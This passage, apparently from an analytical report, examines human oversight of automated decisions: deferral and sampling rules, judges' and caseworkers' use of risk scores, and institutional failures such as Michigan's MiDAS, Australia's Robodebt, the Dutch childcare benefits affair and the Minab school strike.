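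Saketos and colleagues include the review queue in their deferral rule. Their software defers a case to a person only if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of delaying other cases. This delay grows with the backlog. In a simple version of their model, where at most one review finishes at a time, the eleventh case in the queue adds eleven times as much waiting as the first. When the queue is full, the software decides every new case itself.

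This is an efficient way to use a fixed staff, and the tests on question-answering data support this when reviewers are slow. But two people with identical files can get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. A deployer would probably find that hard to justify to the person whose file no human reviewed.

### Sampling the cases that the system keeps

When the software decides a case itself, nobody learns whether its answer was right. Saketos and colleagues show how this can cause problems in a system that learns as it runs. If the software happens to do well on its first few cases at some confidence level, it may stop deferring cases at that level and never collect the evidence that would correct its overestimate of its accuracy. Their solution is to start with a pessimistic estimate, so that experts see more cases until there is some evidence that the software is accurate.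 However, they also assume that experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level never changes.

A deployer that can't rely on those assumptions should keep sending people a random sample of the cases the system keeps. Suppose reviewers recheck 400 of the 8,000, which adds a fifth to their workload. If the error rate is 2 percent, they should find about eight errors, which would suggest a total of between 70 and 310 among the 8,000. That range is wide, but if the rate had risen to 5 percent, they would find about 20 errors, and the deployer would have good reason to move the threshold. The deployer could also take a larger sample from any group it is worried about. Rechecking 100 cases of people with unusual records would reveal about 40 errors.

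The reviewers should not know which cases are in the sample or what the software decided. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue also gives the reviewers some easier cases to compare the hard ones with.

A quick human check may be less accurate than the software on these cases. If reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, they will disagree with the software about 27 times in the sample and be right in only about eight of those. The deployer needs a better way to settle the disagreements, such as a second reviewer or a call to the applicant. The MASAI researchers could wait two years and consult a cancer registry, but nothing comparable exists for most people who were refused a job.

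### When someone asks for a human

Suppose a woman asks for a human to decide her case, which is one of the 8,000 left to the software. In cases like hers, the software is wrong 2 percent of the time and people are wrong 5 percent of the time, so a rule that minimises errors would refuse her request.

The law may well require the opposite, since the GDPR can entitle her to human intervention after a solely automated decision, even one the software made with high confidence. The 2,000 people whose cases got a meaningful review because the software's confidence was low have no such right under Article 22.

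Her request also provides evidence that was not available to the deferral rule, since contested decisions are probably wrong more often than the rest. Suppose that all 8,000 kept decisions are refusals, and that 30 percent of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, compared with 3 percent of those rightly refused. There would be about 283 requests, of which 48 would concern wrong decisions. That is an error rate of 17 percent, much closer to the rate among the deferred cases than to the 2 percent among all kept decisions.

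A deployer could therefore combine deferral with review on request. Whether this reduces errors depends mainly on what new information the reviewer gets. If she only rereads the file and is wrong 15 percent of the time, she corrects about 41 wrong refusals and reverses about 35 correct ones, for a net gain of six. If the applicants send new documents and her error rate falls to 5 percent, she corrects 46 and wrongly reverses 12, for a net gain of 34. This prevents about one error for every eight reviews, which is slightly better than deferral.

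The conflict is sharper when the number of reviewers is fixed, because each request then takes the place of a deferred case. Returning 283 typical deferred cases to the software adds about 28 errors. Granting the requests still produces slightly fewer errors than refusing them if reviewers get new evidence, but over 20 more if they don't, and most of those errors affect people who didn't request a review. A deployer can avoid this tradeoff by hiring about 14 percent more review capacity or by having reviewers contact the applicant before they decide.

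Requests for a human may be rare where people have little to complain about. In MASAI, 172 women opted out, or 0.2 percent of those who came for screening. The English trial also lets women decline. But women who opt out of these trials are declining to take part in research before anyone has refused them anything, so the MASAI rate is weak evidence of how many rejected borrowers would ask for a human.

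Deployers also have to decide whether requests for human review join the same queue as deferred cases. If they do, a wave of complaints will lengthen the queue, and under a rule like that of Saketos and colleagues, the software would decide more cases itself. Some of the people in those cases will then complain too. A separate group of reviewers for requests would prevent this, though they might be idle in quiet weeks.

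Even then, 112 of the 160 people whom the software wrongly refused never ask for human review. A random sample of 5 percent would include about six of them.

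## How judges and caseworkers use risk scores

When courts and child welfare agencies use risk scores, an official almost always makes the decision, so a score's effect depends on how the official uses it.

The Intercept (2020) reports that police in Hardin County, Kentucky, arrested Demontez Campbell for third-degree burglary after what he says was a domestic dispute at his own house. A pretrial officer told him that the state's algorithm had assessed him. His record contained theft and drug-related charges but nothing violent at that point. He was also from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, which the authorities took as a sign that he might flee, even though he lived in the house where police arrested him.

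### What a risk score predicts

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. It does not measure guilt, and it measures future crime only imperfectly, because arrests also depend on where the police look.

Many of these tools are simple. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reproduces the checklist that Kentucky introduced in March 2011. Each "yes" added points, with more points for more serious factors. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A pretrial officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes without hearing the point total.

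A risk score ranks people by risk, but someone still has to choose what happens at each level. In Kentucky, the legislature made that choice in a June 2011 law, HB463, which recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that 90 percent of cases fell into those two levels, but judges had been granting such lenient bail in only 32 percent. The cut-off was a political choice, and the same checklist could have supported a much harsher one. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release without money bail only for scores below 4, not below 14.

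### What happened in Kentucky

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the reform. Judges considerably changed the bail they set, but releases rose only slightly, partly because many defendants had already been paying their bail and going home. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial arrests rose along with releases, though the reform's supporters had hoped for an improvement without such drawbacks.

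Judges also differed widely between counties, which a statewide average doesn't show. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that the share of cases in which defendants were released without monetary conditions ranged from 5 percent in one county to 68 percent in another. Two people with the same risk score could be treated very differently depending on where they were arrested.

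This variation complicates the evidence on race. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, while Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends. An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), helps reconcile these findings. Judges in whiter counties responded more to the recommendation, which widened the statewide gap in bail decisions even where no individual judge treated Black defendants differently. But regional trends cannot explain Albright's other finding, that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

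### Why a recommendation changes decisions

Albright used about 131,000 Kentucky cases to test whether a recommendation does more than convey information. Judges could already ask for the risk level before HB463 added a recommendation, and the formula stayed the same afterwards. If the recommendation only conveyed information, it should have made little difference.

The share of low- and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. There was no similar rise for high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Albright then compared cases just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the reform, cases just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the reform, because the risk label changed at the cut-off and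 people just above it more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 40 percent over the 16 percent rate of lenient bail among cases with a score of 14.

HB463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which makes the effect of the recommendation harder to isolate. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After correcting for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

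Albright attributes the results to judges' concern about blame. A judge looks careless if someone they release then commits a crime, but less so if the state recommended the release. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Judges may have felt they ought to respect a recommendation that came from a statute. They also had to give a reason for disagreeing with it, although "flight risk" was enough.

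An official may follow an algorithm's advice without believing it. Albright cites a school therapist's worry about releasing someone whom an algorithm has marked as high risk. The therapist might have good reason to disagree and still decide that the personal risk is too great.

### The missing outcomes

A researcher can't tell whether an override was a mistake without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains a man the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. The lender in the earlier example had the same problem with the applicants it refused.

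Evaluating a risk algorithm only on people who were released can make it look better than it is. If judges are good at spotting the riskiest people among those with low scores and detain them, the low-scoring people who are released will behave well, and the algorithm's worst mistakes will be missing from the data.

One solution uses differences in leniency between judges. In an invented example, three judges receive similar groups of low-scoring defendants because the court assigns cases by shift. The first judge releases 70 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released miss court or get arrested. That rate is 11 percent for the second judge, who releases 80 percent, and 12 percent for the third, who releases 90 percent. Extending this trend suggests that the rate would be about 13 percent if a judge released everyone. That figure estimates the algorithm's result if it had released the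 whole group, including people all three judges would have detained.

The method works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random, since a judge who always gets the easy cases would look skilled. It also assumes that the line continues as expected. The alternative is to randomize whether judges see the score, as researchers did in Wisconsin.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences in leniency to study bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and judges released 83 percent of defendants, but judges often departed from the recommendation in individual cases. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent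 of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise appear to predict well merely by releasing few people. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, the researchers compared those 800 with the 800 the algorithm ranked as safest.

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people per 1,000 released. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

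These results depend heavily on the method. When the researchers made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges could have been worse than the algorithm. But several other ways of extending the line gave results similar to the main ones.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts outside the score. They did not override more often than the other judges, or for defendants who looked different on paper. In one report reproduced in the paper, the algorithm recommended releasing a homeless defendant with regular check-ins. The pretrial officer had added that the defendant showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others attached more to demographic factors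 such as race.

The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had about as many years of experience.

The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling for people they released, which might itself prevent misconduct. If it did, part of these judges' advantage came from the conditions they set, and the comparison overstates how well they predicted misconduct.

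These judges also had little chance to learn anything in person. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence about officials who reread a file, but weaker evidence about those who investigate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so public pressure changed decisions without improving them. This supports Albright's point about blame, since a visible mistake is more damaging to a judge around an election.

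### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, random assignment determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on age and criminal history. The judge then either imposed cash bail or released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

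With random assignment, researchers can compare error rates even though some outcomes are missing. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later rearrested | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 550 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

The judge made ten fewer wrong releases with the score. Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number, *N*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, whichever decision they received. The judge imposed unnecessary cash bail on *N* − 550 people without the score and *N* − 580 with it, which is 30 fewer. The score therefore prevented 40 errors in total, whatever *N* is.

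In the real trial, the score had no significant effect on the judge's error rate, but it raised agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, so the judge was paying some attention to it. Without the score, the judge and the tool disagreed in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, mostly because the tool was harsher.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance. They could still establish that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The data favoured the judge if one unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest, and favoured neither at lower values. The researchers also tried Llama 3, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, and it also did worse than the judge.

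This finding can be reconciled with the study of 62 judges, in which the algorithm usually outperformed them. That study held the release rate constant, so it tested who ranked defendants better. In Wisconsin, the tool's recommendations were also harsher, and a tool can rank people reasonably well but set the threshold in the wrong place. If an agency finds that its officials override the tool in one direction, it should therefore consider moving the threshold before it blames the officials.

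The Wisconsin results are interim and come from one judge's decisions, so they can't show how a typical judge would respond. This judge might resemble the skilled minority in the other study.

### Screening reports of child abuse

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. The county helps decide which children are removed, so the score partly predicts the county's own later actions as well as harm to the child.

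A technical fault made the tool show the wrong score for some reports, which created an accidental test of whether screeners would follow it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners could not see the correct score, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

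Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in how often a report led to an investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm handled badly. The evidence on whether their decisions were also more accurate was less clear.

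Grimon and Mills tested the effect on children more directly in *Better Together?*, a field experiment that gave child protection workers access to a risk score for randomly selected reports. Access reduced hospital visits for child injuries by roughly 30 percent and narrowed racial disparities. Hospital records are useful here because they can include an injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. But they omit neglect that never leads to a hospital visit, and because serious injuries are rare, the size of the effect is considerably uncertain.

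Grimon and Mills's analysis of discussion notes suggests that the score changed what workers talked about, letting them focus more on details of the allegation that it did not cover. This would explain how the tool could help even though workers with the score did not simply investigate more of the children it ranked as high risk. A study that measured only agreement with the score would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

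### Advice that matches a stereotype

An official can follow a score for some groups and disregard it for others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" when people accept advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of a performance prediction.

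In the first experiment, the 605 participants showed no greater deference to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. In the second, the 904 participants followed negative advice more readily when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so this bias in how people used advice was not specific to software.

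The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but no experiment tested these civil servants before the scandal, so they may have been less biased than the general public all along.

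Green and Chen (2019) found a similar problem in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 online workers to predict defendants' behaviour before trial, with or without a risk score. The score improved predictions, but people who saw it still did worse than the score alone. It also pushed their estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones. A tool that met some standard of fairness by itself could still lead to unequal decisions. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect anyone's liberty.

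*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Their employers had apparently not given them the intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

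Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to make bias visible to people as they made decisions. In a small experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 non-experts granted or denied parole to fictional candidates. The researchers copied each criminal history across different combinations of race and sex, so that neither could legitimately predict reoffending. Every participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

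The charts significantly reduced ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided decisions, and improved performance. But they made decisions only marginally fairer than the same kind of balanced recommendations did without charts, so most of the improvement over unaided judgement may have come from the recommendations. The researchers also generated the displayed bias levels at random, so participants could not have learned anything true about a particular AI from them. Any benefit from the charts probably came from the reminder to think about bias. It is unknown whether such a reminder would still work after someone had reviewed hundreds of parole files.

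### When discretion adds information

Officials improved on a score when they knew a relevant fact it didn't include and could judge how much that fact mattered. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, and the better bail judges took more notice of a defendant's mental health or lack of money. Extra information alone wasn't enough, since the weaker judges had the same reports but used them in ways that added random error to their decisions. A judge who never learns which defendants came back to court may think an out-of-state address is as informative as a psychiatric crisis.

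The same freedom to override therefore has very different effects depending on the official. Angelova and colleagues point out that skilled judges can improve decisions even where most of their colleagues would do better to follow the algorithm strictly. A court can't identify the skilled judges by seniority or by how often they override. The study had about 610 cases per judge, and an agency with a handful of caseworkers will seldom have enough data to rank them. It can still randomise who sees the score, as in Wisconsin, and read officials' reasons for overriding it to find poor ones, such as "flight risk" when that means only that a man comes from a town an hour away.

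## How human review fails inside organisations

The better bail judges improved on the algorithm because they had information the algorithm lacked and were free to use it. An organisation can take away that information or freedom without changing its written review procedure, and the reviewers' ability then makes little difference.

### Ten seconds for fifty claims

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check claims for treatment that patients had already received. The news organisation ProPublica described it in March 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. If a test or procedure wasn't on the list of those Cigna would pay for with the patient's diagnosis, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors could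 sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. There were too few doctors to read the files, so they had to skip them whether or not anyone told them to.

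Managers can also pressure reviewers more directly. Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna until 2022, told ProPublica that managers tracked doctors' output and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna said it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently.

Cigna also said that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because the treatment has already taken place. The first claim is fair, since matching two codes requires no AI. But an unpaid claim can leave a patient with a bill, and as with Medicare Advantage, the company could expect few appeals. It estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal in one test. The number of patients who ended up paying is not publicly known. Patients filed a proposed class action in California in July 2023, and a judge allowed part of it to proceed in March 2025.

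### Reviewers who had to apply the software's rules

Giving reviewers more time would not have solved the problem in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed if-then rules that the agency called logic trees.

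When an employer's wage records didn't fit someone's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. If they didn't reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post, the rules treated them as having committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information. MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and if the person didn't pay, it started seizing their tax refunds and wages. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using, according to another opinion from the same court.

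Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account, which she did not answer. A year later, the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty, and she later filed for bankruptcy. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, which was careless but is weak evidence of fraud.

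Agency staff decided some cases themselves, but they had to use the same logic trees. An examiner might suspect that a claimant had moved house and never seen the questionnaire, but the rules still required a finding of fraud. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that no one had appealed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

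| Original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state therefore reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an earlier review of some of these cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Investigators may have prevented many wrong findings, as the table suggests, but the program might also have referred the stronger cases to them. Either way, fraud findings that involved a person were still wrong nearly half the time. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings were reversed had been overpaid without intending fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing.

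Many of the errors came from how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency estimated weekly wages, so an investigator who followed the method carefully would repeat them. The agency often had only an employer's total wages for a quarter, which it spread evenly over the weeks. Khadija Cole's file, for example, showed her earning exactly $733.45 every week for three months. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals among the first 14,454 staff-involved cases reviewed that year.

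### The cost of disagreeing

Before MiDAS, Michigan's examiners had been reluctant to accuse people of fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to reverse this culture. It suggested that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it, but that examiners need a manager's approval to disagree with the software.

Review can still catch errors under such a rule. Allegheny County's call screeners also needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and they still rejected many of the faulty scores. The rule's effect probably depends on what the managers want. In Michigan, the fund that received the agency's penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M*. This growth doesn't prove that anyone wanted false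 accusations, but the money gave the agency little financial reason to look for them.

UnitedHealth reportedly set employees a target of keeping patients' stays close to nH Predict's estimates. This would have discouraged disagreement more directly, because employees could miss the target by overriding an estimate even when they were right to do so.

### Records that couldn't show who decided

When Cahoo and four others sued, two of the contractors behind MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases. The agency's witness said an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. But the changes that closed her case appeared in the log beside the word "batch", which marked an automatic step. Those changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

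Even where the log named employees, it could show only that someone had edited a file, not whether they had considered an innocent explanation. The judge decided that, at that stage of the lawsuit, it didn't matter whether a person or the program had made the finding, since both applied the same rules.

An organisation with records like these can't learn much from its reviewers. If examiners had noted each case where they thought the logic trees were wrong, the averaging problem might have become obvious within weeks. Instead, complaints accumulated in the appeals system, where the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

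The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Most of those affected got nothing from the settlement. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the state's supreme court excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 3,206 of them filed claims.

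Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The law might not have helped people whose cases went to an examiner who had to follow the logic trees.

### Making people disprove a calculation

Averaging did even more damage in Australia. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services looked for benefit recipients who had earned more than they reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had underreported their income.

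Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her earnings averaged over the whole year are 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the department concludes that she hid 13,000 dollars. The calculation works only for people with steady earnings, which many benefit recipients don't have.

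The department invited her to prove it wrong and demanded repayment if she couldn't. Some cases went back to 2010. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements that were several years old, although the department had the legal power to obtain them itself.

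Reversing the burden of proof in this way also removes most of the reviewer's work. The department did not need an employee to establish what the woman had earned in March, because it could create the debt if she did not respond. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission into the scheme, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of a rigid system of business rules, so this was not AI either.

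Human oversight of the whole scheme also failed, because officials withheld information from the people overseeing it. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not comply with social security law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The department had paused the scheme for improvements, but then resumed it and continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

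About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them. It also paid about A$112 million under an initial class action settlement. A court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and Services Australia expects some people to wait until at least mid-2028 for their share, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

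### A flag without a reason

Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved machine learning. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials did not see why the model had given an application a high score. The model used whether the applicant was Dutch as one factor, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

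Reviewers could have discounted a score if they had known that nationality had raised it. A reviewer who saw only that the application was high-risk had to guess what was wrong and would naturally look for a fault. Many files contained one, such as a missing signature or a childcare bill the parent had not paid in full.

As the authority interpreted the law, a parent who couldn't account for even a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, so until then an official who thought the outcome was absurd had the case law against her.

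The model explains only part of the affair. In one group of cases, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of families who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She had the competence and information that a good reviewer needs, but no power to change the outcome.

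A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised each affected parent at least 30,000 euros and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

### Employers who think a person decides

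Reviews can also fail without anyone meaning to mislead the people affected. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 British employers who spoke to the data protection regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of these employers thought their tools were only supporting decisions made by people.

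The mistake is easy to make because people in these companies do look closely at the applicants they hire. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and tests all the candidates who meet the basic requirements. Automation saves companies the most time on rejections, so reviewing those properly would also add the most work.

These employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not introduced the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, but they rarely explained clearly to applicants what the software did, so applicants had little reason to use those procedures.

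The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to individual applicants. The findings therefore can't show how many applicants were unfairly rejected, and they have not led to compensation for anyone. Employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer, so the problem may be more common than the sample suggests.

The recruitment findings suggest that companies' survey answers about checking AI can mean little. In research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 percent of organisations using AI say they check its output, and only 2 percent report no oversight. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just recruitment software. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to accept that their decisions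 are automated and add the safeguards, because reviewing every candidate meaningfully would be too demanding.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Military officers who approve targets face some of the same pressures as office reviewers, with far worse consequences. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based largely on interviews with unnamed officials, describes the Pentagon's internal investigation.

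The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, but American intelligence still listed the site as a military facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people choosing targets were unlikely to see the warning.

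Planners put the site into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and uses AI to help officers manage targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take staff hours, but much of that work now took minutes, and the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team of specialists in preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. It is unclear whether one would have noticed the school.

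The officials said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. If so, they made an omission error, taking the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but its users counted on a check it didn't perform. The outdated entry could also have misled planners working without AI, although they would have had more time to question it.

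Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in March to share the truth about the strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, the Pentagon had not released its report, although officials said it had been all but complete for several months. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, normally the first step towards redress for the families.

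### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

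The idea fits the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had relied on one person to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

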